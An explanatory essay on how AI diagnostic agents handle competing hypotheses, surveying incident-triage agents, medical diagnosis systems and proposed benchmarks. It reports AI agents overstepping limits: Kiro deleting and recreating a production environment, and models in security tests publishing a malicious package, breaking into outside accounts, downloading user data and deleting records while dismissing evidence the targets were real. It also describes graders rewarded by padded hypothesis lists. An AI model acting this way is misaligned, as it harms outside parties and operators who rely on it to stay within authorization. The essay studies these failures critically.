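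*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that responds to alarms for the team behind Kiro. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm reported that one model's answers were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis, its evidence and a recommended next step less than 14 minutes later.

Somarouthu writes that the agent had ruled out every competing hypothesis, but its diagnosis still included two possible causes, a software bug or a problem with scaling capacity, and left the on-call engineer to decide what to do. The diagnosis was incomplete, though reporting both causes was better than picking one without evidence.

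An investigation from the previous week is a better example of testing a hypothesis before accepting it. The alarm looked like a capacity shortage affecting a whole model, an explanation similar to the one that misled Claude. The agent matched each error to the part of the system that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of errors came from just two of the team's isolated groups of servers. A model-wide shortage should have affected the other groups too. The agent then checked whether the groups had unequal quotas, which exposed a bug in another system that the service depended on. Somarouthu also writes that the remaining groups had no errors, which leaves 3.5% of the errors unexplained.

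The agent only read data in 96.9% of its tool calls. Its access to the team's AWS accounts is read-only, and engineers decide whether to act on a diagnosis and review any new playbook the agent drafts. These limits guard against over-escalation, but the percentage doesn't measure how good the diagnoses are, because reading the wrong logs would count the same as reading the right ones.

The team also admits a failure in how the agent learns. When an engineer corrects the agent, the system saves the correction as a lesson and gives it to every future session. At one point the system accepted whatever text was waiting, so it stored raw ticket comments as lessons. A stray guess in a comment could then have become an early cue in unrelated investigations.

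In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, the engineer Sachin Malhotra describes a similar arrangement for the automated system that builds and tests the company's code. One night, 44 tests on a new service were not running. Claude traced this to a setting that someone had switched on that morning, and said it was safe to switch off. A colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the rules for skipping the tests were gone and errors were back to normal. Checking the rules tested the proposed cause directly, which checking only for a general recovery would not have done.

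Claude's first analysis takes a median of 14 minutes, and in its quickest reports it has named a root cause within four. Malhotra acknowledges that it is not always right the first time, but gives no figure for how often it is wrong. The article also specifies which paid plan readers need to set up the same agent.

Before each investigation, Claude reads a log of past incidents, so its first hypothesis reflects what has gone wrong recently. The Etsy engineers similarly relied on their memory of past incidents. Starting from past incidents saves time when a fault returns, but it could draw an agent towards a familiar cause when the fault is new. After Malhotra drew a conclusion from a settings file without checking the metrics, Claude added a log entry advising future sessions to "query the data first, then theorize".

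Claude usually proposes fixes as code changes, which an engineer reviews. Malhotra has also built a separate agent that has Malhotra's own permissions and can turn new features up or down during a release.

### Outages at Amazon

Kiro was also reportedly involved in an AWS outage in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, four people told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let Kiro make changes to the system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that a service customers use to manage costs had an outage.

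Amazon blames the outage on user error, not AI. It says that someone had misconfigured an access role, that the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* adds that two people must normally approve Kiro's changes, but Kiro was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

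Kiro's permissions explain how it could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but the agent may still have judged badly. Deleting a running system to fix a problem looks like over-escalation. It is impossible to tell whether anchoring played any part, because none of these accounts gives Kiro's diagnosis or the evidence it had seen. It may have misunderstood the fault, or understood it and chosen the wrong remedy.

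In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, and links a crash to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent took from an old wiki. An agent that trusts an outdated page may reason correctly from false information, so telling it to consider more hypotheses might not help. Amazon disputes the wider story and has said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI (Fortune, 2026).

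### Models that discounted evidence that their targets were real

Anthropic has published far more about how its models reasoned in four incidents where they broke into real systems during security tests. The models were trying to find a hidden piece of data, not to diagnose a failure, but each acted on a belief about its surroundings that it could have tested. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth in September 2026.

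| Model | Belief | Evidence it discounted or did not seek | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Many signs of real websites and outside companies | Published a malicious software package and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | It was on a complete replica of the internet | Most results of its own tests | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real |
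| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company was part of the exercise | Whether it had permission to attack the company | Downloaded user data and deleted records |

Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but assumed it was a permitted target because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional one. The model almost never questioned this assumption, which resembles premature closure. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model ran tests but misread the results.

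Mythos 5 is the clearest case of failure to update. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognized evidence that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions. The gap may be partly because the researchers asked the copies directly, whereas the original model had to raise the question unprompted.

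Mythos 5 had good reason to believe at first that it was in a simulation, because the testers had told it so. But enough contrary evidence should overturn even a strong prior. If the odds begin at 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each independent clue is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, seven clues are enough to make the real internet more likely. Mythos 5 instead treated signs of reality as proof of how elaborate the simulation was, so no result could count against its belief.

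The mistaken belief does not fully explain what the model did. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. With this evidence, the model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from publishing the package by that route.

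At one point, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. By the treatment threshold, acting on that estimate made sense only if the harm of being wrong was less than 19 times the benefit of being right, and the benefit was solving a practice exercise. Doubt alone should therefore have been enough to stop the model. When asked why it was continuing despite the risk, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%.

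Mythos 5 also seems to have been harder to stop once it had started. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the task's limits, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. An engineer's warning early in a long incident might lose its effect in the same way, though nobody tested that here.

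Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the four incidents to both weak operational security and the models' own behaviour. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented all four. The models were also running without the protections that the company adds to released products. They would still have reasoned badly in isolated environments.

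Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. The same problem arises when reading a diagnostic agent's trajectory for signs of anchoring, because the written reasoning may not show what led to an action.

### Why these stories do not give a failure rate

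Ordinary failures would reveal the most about anchoring, but they are the least likely to become public. Companies publish successes to sell agents, and failures usually come out when they harm outsiders or when employees talk to reporters. When an agent spends twenty minutes on a wrong theory before an engineer finds the fault, nobody has a reason to write about it.

Companies also edit their internal records. Fortune reports that an Amazon document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that the reference to AI had disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. According to Palcuie, Claude tends to jump to a single root cause when it drafts an incident report, and the result reads convincingly. Unless someone checks the draft, the agent's premature conclusion enters the company's official record. Human reviewers can be biased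 too, because they find more bias in a case when they know it ended badly.

Some operators publish counts. An operator writing for CNCF (2026) reports about 12 investigations a day, of which roughly 40% need no further work because the cause is obvious, but does not say how many diagnoses were wrong. Somarouthu mentions hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs, so the correction rate could be 2% (200 in 9,000) or 45% (900 in 2,000), and a correction may not involve a wrong diagnosis.

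The rate of security incidents at Anthropic depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic first reported three incidents in 141,006 test runs that could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. Its wider search found four in roughly 481 million transcripts, many of which were unrelated to security. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) in a separate evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately provided internet access. None of these figures comes from production use. Live tests have measured how often agents intervene in the wrong place, but none of these operators has published how many diagnoses its agent made and how many were wrong.

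## Attempts to improve how agents handle hypotheses

Developers have been trying to fix these mistakes before knowing how often agents make them. The simplest remedy is to change the agent's instructions. Other remedies train the model itself or change the software around it, for example to make the model keep a list of hypotheses or answer an objection before it finishes. Researchers have compared most of these remedies on written cases and simulated users, and only a few on live systems.

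### Instructions to consider alternatives

Handler and colleagues made models more cautious with a safety prompt. The prompt included instructions on when to abstain, but not on how to compare explanations.

Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, tested whether telling a model to compare explanations improves its diagnoses. They took 100 solved problems from technical forums about mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults, and had Gemini 3.8 Flash either answer directly or analyse competing explanations first. The same model graded each diagnosis from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the solution reported in the forum. The average score was 67.3 for direct answers and 67.5 when the model compared explanations first.

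The score rose to 72.8 when the model could also question a simulated user, who knew only what the forum discussion had revealed before the solution. It asked 3.7 questions on average. Comparing two explanations more carefully cannot show which is right if the fact that distinguishes them is missing.

According to Marozzo and Liò, the medical benchmark MediQ showed that directly prompting models to ask questions can make them less accurate. Designers therefore need a way to decide when a question is worth asking.

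Telling a model to argue against the leading diagnosis carries a different risk, that it will abandon a correct one. The devil's-advocate prompt in *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) guards against this by telling the model to challenge every proposed diagnosis, but to vote for removing one only if it can give a specific counterargument from the patient's notes.

Delaying a model's answer is harder on a live system than in an exam. Fang and colleagues prevented early answers by withholding the question until the end, but an on-call agent knows the question from the start because an alarm prompts the investigation. Longer reasoning is the nearest substitute, but in Fu and colleagues' live tests it more than doubled the price of a trial without clearly improving the results.

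A more concrete approach is to give the agent a ready-made tool for running a test that distinguishes between hypotheses. Elastic, which sells software for searching telemetry, demonstrates this with an incident that began around the time of a release. Its agent compared the share of requests that failed on the new and old versions and found 27.2% and 28.2%, respectively. The agent ruled out the release and traced the failure to another cause in 72 seconds.

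The agent in the checkout example needed this same comparison, which took three query tools and about two dozen lines of query text to build. However, this is one vendor's demonstration, and the test can mislead. For example, a faulty release may exhaust the capacity of a database that the old version also uses, causing both versions to fail. Ready-made tests also cover only the rival explanations that someone thought of in advance.

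### Keeping rivals open until something tests them

In Marozzo and Liò's own system, the Solution Investigator Agent (SIA), one part interviews the user and proposes a diagnosis. A second part keeps a weighted list of possible causes, and a third looks for observations that would count against the current leading explanation.

In their example, an apartment water pump sometimes fails to start. One part may attribute this to the pressure switch and the other to a worn starting capacitor. SIA then asks whether the motor is silent or hums when it fails. A hum makes the switch a less likely cause because it shows power is reaching the motor, but it doesn't prove the capacitor is at fault. If the user doesn't know, the weights stay the same and the question remains open.

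Even when its two diagnoses agree, SIA looks for a rival diagnosis that no answer has yet challenged and asks about it, unless it has used its 20 questions or has no useful question left. This rule targets premature closure without relying on the model's stated confidence.

The weights follow a formula similar to Bayes' rule:

new weight = (old weight × factor) / (sum of old weight × factor over all hypotheses)

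The factor reflects how well an answer fits each hypothesis, but SIA limits it so that one answer can change the odds between two hypotheses by at most a factor of 2. In the checkout example, slow old servers should have changed the odds from 2 to 1 in favour of the release to 9 to 1 against it. With SIA's limit, the odds would only become even, and it would take five such results to move them as far as one should have. The limit protects against a misread answer, but it also makes the weights change too little when the evidence is strong. This does little harm in SIA because the weights do not decide the final diagnosis.

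Marozzo and Liò removed one component at a time and reran the same 100 cases. The second column of the table gives the score of the best diagnosis the system listed, whether or not the system chose it.

| Version of SIA | Final diagnosis | Best diagnosis on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.2 | 89.2 |
| Without weight updates | 78.5 | 88.5 |
| Without adding new hypotheses | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Without the final comparison of diagnoses | 76.0 | 89.2 |
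| Without follow-up questions | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Without the search for contrary evidence | 74.0 | 85.5 |
| Without any structured investigation | 72.8 | 84.7 |

The search for contrary evidence seems to add about 5 points and the weights less than 1. The smaller differences could easily be due to chance, since the complete system's score has a 95% confidence interval of 72.7 to 83.7. SIA's overall advantage is better supported because it also appeared with other models. It scored 6.2 points more than simple questioning with GPT-5.6 Terra and 7.7 more with Claude Sonnet 5.

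A long list of hypotheses did not help without a good way to choose from it. Marozzo and Liò also adapted Tree of Thoughts, a method that develops several lines of reasoning and discards the weaker ones. It recorded 21 hypotheses per case, more than twice as many as SIA, and its lists usually contained a good diagnosis (84.0 on average). But the diagnosis it chose averaged 61.5, the lowest of any method, including answering directly.

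SIA asked 5.2 questions per case. In a small trial, ten technically trained users gave it 3.0 out of 5 for time efficiency, compared with 4.8 for direct answers, although they preferred SIA overall. When the researchers added a plausible but wrong guess to ten cases, SIA adopted the guess in two.

All of this took place in conversation. SIA asked users only for information they might already have and never requested a new physical test. An agent on a live system can run the test itself, and the test may disturb the system.

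### The panel of doctors in MAI-DxO

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) also assigns one part of the system to argue against the leading diagnosis. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with a few sentences about the patient. The system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals only what the system asks for.

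In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser selects up to three tests per round that best separate the leading diagnoses. Dr. Challenger looks for signs of anchoring, points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests, and Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

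One published transcript concerns a woman with thickened tissue around her heart and kidneys. The panel's debate, a few lines of one model's output, began with IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, as the leading diagnosis. Dr. Challenger noted that bone involvement could point to a rarer condition, Erdheim-Chester disease, but agreed that a blood test for IgG4 should come first because it was quicker and cheaper. The result was normal, and the panel moved IgG4-related disease down to third.

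The Gatekeeper had made up that blood result, as it does for any test missing from the published case. Because it has access to the correct diagnosis, its invented results might point to the answer more clearly than real ones would. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged eight as potentially problematic and judged that none gave away the diagnosis.

The table compares versions of MAI-DxO with the same model, OpenAI's o3, working alone. The costs are estimated US prices for visits and tests.

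| System | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

A single panel was more accurate than o3 alone and cost less, but only the difference in cost was statistically significant. Accuracy rose by an average of 11 percentage points across models, and weaker models improved more.

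Part of the saving may come from mentioning the cost of tests in the prompt. The prompt for o3 alone did not say that tests cost money, and it told the model to request enough tests to reach a diagnosis. A fairer comparison would include the panel's advice about cost and rival diagnoses in the single model's prompt.

*Science* published a later version of the study in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the hardest cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the rates were 80% and 47%. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) also describes the tool as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. These comparisons with physicians cannot show whether the panel handles hypotheses better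 than the same model would alone.

### What the challenger adds

Nori and colleagues did not test MAI-DxO with only Dr. Challenger removed, so the role's separate effect is unknown. They credit the role because, in cases they read where MAI-DxO and o3 alone disagreed, MAI-DxO often looked for contrary evidence while o3 seemed to anchor on first impressions. They knew the answers when they read these cases, so hindsight may have biased their judgement.

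Their most detailed example mainly illustrates the role of Dr. Hypothesis, because the decisive step was thinking of the correct hypothesis rather than attacking a wrong one. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 pursued antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. When the panel took the case, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison found in the hospital in the first round. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

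*GraphDx* (2026), which presents a competing system, also casts doubt on the panel's benefit for weaker models. In its tests on exam-style cases, MAI-DxO improved accuracy with DeepSeek-V3, but its score fell sharply with the smaller Llama 3.3. On real hospital records with DeepSeek-V3, MAI-DxO did poorly and cost $1,497, compared with $340 for GraphDx. Developers of a rival system have little incentive to tune MAI-DxO well, but the results suggest that a panel may need a capable model to simulate it.

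Two experiments isolated the effect of arguing against the leading hypothesis, with different results. Removing this step from SIA lowered its score by 5.2 points. *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) tested a medical system called DxChain on 1,000 heart cases, adding one stage at a time. A planning stage raised accuracy from 75.4% to 86.7%. After a debate between an "angel" and a "devil" was added, accuracy was 86.3%, or four fewer correct diagnoses. The debate did make the written reports more similar to the reference text, so a judge who read only the reports might have thought it helped.

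SIA's challenger may have done better because it chooses questions and can bring in new facts. SIA lost 4.2 points when the follow-up questions were removed, almost as much as when the challenger was removed. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. Its models reconsidered hospital cases with one detail changed. Inserting a new finding typically moved the probability of a diagnosis by 0.163, while altering existing findings had little effect.

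A challenger is therefore most promising when it can run a query. If it can only argue, it lengthens the investigation and may give the model no new evidence. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) similarly cautions that role-playing alone does not establish clinical validity.

### Running several investigations

Running several independent investigations can protect against one that starts badly. Combining several MAI-DxO panels raised o3's accuracy from 81.9% to 85.5%, but raised the average cost by about $2,400 a case because each panel ordered its own tests. On a live system, parallel agents can usually read the same telemetry safely, but they would interfere with one another if they all made repairs.

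Datadog, a monitoring software company, uses a branching search. Its agent tests a hypothesis, splits it into more specific ones if the evidence supports it, and drops it otherwise. This keeps the search manageable, but an agent that drops the correct branch after misreading one graph may never return to it. Tree of Thoughts also discards branches, and it did badly in Marozzo and Liò's comparison.

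An agent can use past incidents to decide where to look next. *SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, describes an agent that Microsoft uses for incidents in its cloud databases. Software turned records of more than 1,300 incidents into a map of over 10,000 problems, actions and the links between them. The agent retrieves the relevant part of the map, runs read-only queries and reads the results. If it finds no suitable action there, it moves to a different part.

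SuperDRI reached a mitigation in more than 90% of 61 past incidents that the researchers had kept out of the map. We would need the same agent's results without the map to know whether the map was responsible. SuperDRI's rule for changing direction also applies only when the agent runs out of suitable actions, so an agent with plenty of plausible next steps could continue along a wrong path despite contrary evidence.

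### A model that only chooses among options

The SREGym team tried separating the choice of hypothesis from the rest of the investigation. It used Jev, a fast and inexpensive model that picks from supplied options and does not write commands or reports. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials.

In the first arrangement, a language-model agent diagnosed and repaired the incidents. Jev helped rank the tests the agent proposed and reviewed its evidence before it submitted a diagnosis. Ranking could favour a test that distinguished between possible causes over one that confirmed the agent's current hypothesis, and a review could catch an agent that was about to stop too soon. But Jev could rank only the tests the agent had thought of, so the arrangement offered little protection against a cause the agent had never considered.

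The second trial used ordinary software instead of a language-model agent. The software collected settings, events, logs and resource use from the live system and summarized the signs of failure for each component. Jev chose a likely source, and the software gathered more detail about it. Jev then decided whether that component was the origin of the failure, affected by another component or unrelated, and selected the evidence that best supported its answer. If the evidence did not support the component as the origin, the software moved on to another.

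In one case, a web server kept running out of memory. Its template allowed 256 mebibytes, but the running copy had only 16, because a rule that edits programs as they start was rewriting the limit. The collecting software detected the mismatch and found the rule that applied to this server. Jev then chose the server from 27 components and the mismatch from 26 items as the key evidence. The diagnosis was correct, though the software had inferred that the rule caused the change. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the collecting software did much of the diagnostic work.

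The system tried to diagnose each of 21 faults five times, and 80 of the 105 diagnoses passed (76.2%). GPT-6 Astra graded them using SREGym's nine questions. The median diagnosis took 14.6 seconds, and Jev accounted for about half a second of that. Jev cost an estimated 15 cents for all 105 diagnoses.

The agent passed all five attempts on 16 faults and failed every attempt on the other five, so the trial is closer to 21 observations than 105, and the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from about 55% to 89%. Parallel investigations help only when they make different mistakes, so a majority vote among the five attempts would still have been right 76% of the time, compared with about 91% if the errors had been random.

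Jev cannot choose a cause that is missing from its options. The system also examines one candidate at a time, so it could accept a well-supported first candidate and miss a second fault. Because the system made no repairs, the trial did not test over-escalation.

Jev may also be less reliable as a reviewer when an agent is wrong but persuasive. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared it with 16 other judges. On ordinary judgements, it came within three percentage points of the strongest judge at 0.36% of the price. It fell further behind when it had to check a derivation or reject an elaborately written wrong answer. On several of the tests, the gap was concentrated in decisions where Jev had low confidence. A system that passed uncertain decisions to the stronger judge kept 99% of that judge's accuracy. A reviewer for diagnostic agents could use the same rule, though this experiment did not involve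 live incidents.

### How rewards can teach the wrong habit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely, so what the model learns depends on what the grader rewards.

Suppose the grader gives 1 point for naming the right cause and 0 otherwise. In one attempt at the checkout incident, the agent blames the release without comparing the servers. In another, it compares them first. If the release is at fault, both attempts earn 1 point, so training reinforces skipping the comparison as much as making it.

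Over many incidents, the careful agent should score higher, but perhaps not by much. If the release is at fault in 90% of the training incidents and exhausted connections in the rest, an agent that always blames the release is right 90% of the time. With the likelihoods from the checkout example, an agent that compares the servers is right 94.5% of the time. If the grader deducts 0.05 points for the time a comparison takes, always blaming the release scores slightly higher.

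The habit fails when the incidents change. If releases caused only 60% of failures on the real system, the guessing agent's accuracy would fall to 60%, while the careful agent's would stay at 93%. Varied training incidents and a small penalty for queries would reduce this problem, but a lucky guess would still receive the same reward as a justified answer. Kim and colleagues make the related criticism that tests scoring only the final answer do not show why an agent's reasoning failed.

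A grader could also reward correct causal steps, using labels like those in OpenRCA 2.0, which trace how each fault spread. An agent that named the right service but gave a wrong path to the symptom would then lose points. An agent could still give a likely path without checking it, so the grader should require it to have retrieved evidence for each step.

Rewarding an agent for listing alternatives is easier but worse. Suppose it earns 0.1 points for each rival cause in its report. It can settle on the release as the cause, run the same queries as before, and add "exhausted connections" and "overloaded machine" at the end. This earns 0.2 points for almost no effort, while a query that could rule out the release takes time and may not raise the score. Training would therefore favour longer lists without changing the investigation or the diagnosis.

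A better target is the probability that the agent gives each cause. Suppose the agent's evidence supports a 60% probability that the release is the cause. If the penalty is the square of the error, stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24, and stating 90% gives 0.33. The agent does best by stating the probability that its evidence supports, so this kind of score encourages it to update as Bayes' rule requires. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't encourage this, because the agent would name the release whether it stated 60% or 90%.

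### Training models to ask and to investigate

Much of the work on informative questions comes from medicine and general conversation. Marozzo and Liò describe BED-LLM, which chooses the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most, and MedClarify, which does the same for a list of possible diagnoses. Both explicitly calculate the value of each question, whereas ALFA trains the model on preferences between questions, based on qualities such as clarity, relevance to the diagnosis and avoidance of bias. None of these methods has to account for questions that slow down the system being diagnosed.

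*DBAgent* (Chen, Chen and colleagues) describes an agent trained with reinforcement learning to investigate database incidents and recommend repairs. It reports a success rate 23% above that of the strongest alternative, with invented content in about 5% of the agent's output. The agent also had special tools and a component for reading database signals, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training, or whether training improved the agent's handling of rival hypotheses.

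Datadog released its own model, Scout 1.0, in October 2026. *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the model examines telemetry, tests possible explanations and narrows down the likely causes before an engineer begins work. Datadog tested it on real production alerts. The company trained Scout to make investigations less expensive, so that they can run more often and start earlier. A lower price makes an extra query more worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the model will choose a query that distinguishes between hypotheses, or revise its hypothesis after seeing the result.

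Specialist training may also lose its value as general models improve. In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write that earlier agents were too quick to declare that they had found the answer, and that companies compensated with long prompts, complex search structures and specially trained models. They now find that some of these additions hinder newer models. Their company sells Devin Oncall, a general agent that competes with specialist ones, so the argument also serves its marketing.

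### Evidence from live systems

The clearest comparison on live systems still comes from Stratus, which solved more problems when it undid its failed repairs. Undoing a repair limits the harm from a wrong hypothesis but does not help the agent form a better one.

Rachleff and colleagues report that Devin Oncall diagnosed and repaired every fault in SREGym-Lite, a smaller version of SREGym. The Jev system scored lower, at 76% on diagnosis alone, but the two may not have faced the same faults because the set has changed over time. Devin's perfect score suggests that a capable agent can now handle these faults without a separate challenger or a specially trained model. The result doesn't show which of Devin's features mattered, and once an agent passes every test, the benchmark can no longer measure whether a further remedy helps.

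SuperDRI and Datadog's agents work on real incidents, but success in production doesn't show which remedy worked either. A change that improves one kind of investigation can also make others worse. Barton reports in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* that this happened after Datadog added a feature to its agent. Nothing crashed and no test failed, so the team had no reliable way to notice.

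## How to test hypothesis discipline

A test of hypothesis discipline has to score the investigation as well as the answer, because an agent can name the right cause by luck or the wrong one after careful work with poor telemetry. No such benchmark exists yet, but researchers could build one by combining three methods they already use separately: injecting faults into live systems, comparing cases that differ only in where a distractor appears, and using software to calculate scores from the agent's trajectory.

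### One fault in three versions

Suppose a checkout service slows down because someone has lowered the payment database's connection limit. A few minutes earlier, a harmless release went out to half of the checkout servers, and this release serves as the distractor. Researchers would inject the same fault repeatedly and change only the messages the agent receives.

| Version | Message with the alert | Message after the fifth query |
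|---|---|---|
| No distractor | A routine backup has finished | A routine certificate renewal has finished |
| Early distractor | A new checkout release is on half of the servers | A routine certificate renewal has finished |
| Late distractor | A routine backup has finished | A new checkout release is on half of the servers |

The routine messages give every run the same number of interruptions. In the late version, the agent's tools hide the release until the message arrives. If the agent tries to submit a diagnosis or change the system before its fifth query, it receives the second message then and may continue. Without this rule, the late distractor would look harmless in runs where the agent stopped before seeing it.

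The design follows an experiment by Al Essa and colleagues that varied the position of distractors in medical cases. These invented results show how to interpret the test.

| Correct without distractor | Correct with early distractor | Correct with late distractor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 70% | Anchoring |
| 70% | 60% | 60% | General distraction |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | Too much weight on the newest information |

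The order of the evidence should not change the diagnosis, because Bayes' rule gives the same answer whichever fact comes first. On a live system, though, an early message can also change which queries the agent runs, so the agent may find different evidence. To separate the two effects, researchers can take a run in which a distracting message about a release came early and give a fresh copy of the model everything the agent found, with that message moved to the end. If the copy reaches a better diagnosis, the order itself did harm. If it makes the same mistake, the agent probably went wrong by choosing poor queries.

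If a distractor does equal harm whether it appears early or late, the agent isn't always making an error, because a recent release is a legitimate reason for suspicion. Every test case therefore needs at least one query the agent can run whose result clearly favours the true cause despite the distractor.

### Cases in which caution is wrong

An agent could do well on these cases by distrusting every message and never changing anything. To prevent this, the test should include cases where the early message has the same wording but the release really is at fault. It should also include false alarms and emergencies.

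In a false-alarm test, the alert fires because someone set its threshold too low, and customers notice nothing. The agent loses points for any change to the running service. In an emergency test, all payments fail right after a release, and the agent has a quick, safe and reversible rollback available. It should roll back within two minutes and then continue the diagnosis. An agent that first spends ten minutes comparing hypotheses loses points even if it names the right cause.

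*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses four labels that suit these cases. If a task calls for a change, the agent's response is either a correct action or a missed action. If the task calls for no change, the response is either a correct refusal or a premature commitment. In a test with nine false alarms for every emergency, an agent that never acts would score 90% overall while missing every emergency, so researchers should report the success rates for the two kinds of task separately.

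Im's check tests only whether the agent made a change, so restarting the wrong program in an emergency would count as correct. Each emergency therefore also needs a list of acceptable actions and a deadline.

### Five measures from a trajectory

Before any run, researchers would list the plausible causes of each fault and estimate how likely each query result is under each cause. Doing this in advance limits hindsight bias. Software could then calculate most of the following measures.

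| Measure | Calculation | Main behaviour it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals considered | Other causes that the agent had tested with a query before it first named a cause or changed the system | Premature closure |
| Discriminating tests | Share of queries with a likely result that is at least three times as probable under one plausible cause as under another | Confirmation-seeking |
| Delay in revising | Steps between seeing decisive contrary evidence and dropping the hypothesis | Failure to update |
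| Confidence at first change | The agent's probability for its diagnosis just before it first changes the system, compared with the probability the evidence supports | Over-escalation |
| Net harm | Failed or slow requests during the run, divided by the average for runs without an agent | Over-escalation |

Anchoring is missing from the table because it shows up when the versions are compared. A single label for anchoring can also cover premature closure, as it did in Riddell and colleagues' study.

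A rival hypothesis counts only if the agent tested it, since an agent can list causes without investigating them. Counting queries also works for agents that never write down what they believe. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a research agent that spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on stating or revising a belief.

*DeepRewind* (2026) defines premature commitment differently, for agents that research questions on the web. It counts a commitment as premature if later evidence in the same run contradicts it. Software can check this easily, but an agent that stops immediately after committing gets a perfect score because it collects no later evidence. The list of causes and tests written in advance avoids this problem.

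The share of discriminating tests is a useful measure, but it can't replace a score for correct diagnoses. Jhaveri and colleagues found that prompts to look for counterexamples raised models' success rate at finding a hidden number rule from 42% to 56% on average, and usually raised the ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests. But one such prompt raised the ratio for Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning from 0.35 to 0.57, while its success rate rose only from 6% to 8%.

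Testers should measure the delay in revising by what the agent does as well as what it writes. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that had stopped returning anything relevant. The agents called its results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Yet five of the seven rarely stopped searching and answered after five useless results in a row, doing so on at most 7% of questions. A diagnostic agent could similarly write that it no longer suspects the release but keep querying the new servers.

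Zhang and colleagues also show why tests of timing need a control. Some smaller models answered at the last permitted step regardless of what they had found, and when the researchers doubled the limit from eight actions to sixteen, their answers came later too. A diagnostic agent that always changes its diagnosis at step 8 would seem to respond to contrary evidence that happened to arrive at step 7. Researchers should therefore compare runs with and without the contrary evidence at the same step.

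*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives a Bayesian program the same evidence as the model and compares the probabilities they assign after each step. Researchers can use this method to calculate how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence. The program's answer depends on the probabilities researchers supply, so they should check whether reasonable changes to those inputs would alter the scores.

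Net harm compares runs with an agent to runs without one, a comparison Tian and colleagues introduced. Their results were unstable because they relied on a single run without an agent, so net harm uses the average of several.

### Scoring one investigation

In this invented run of the early-distractor version, the agent starts from an alert that mentions the release.

| Step | Query or action | Result | Discriminating test? |
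|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the error rate | It has risen | No |
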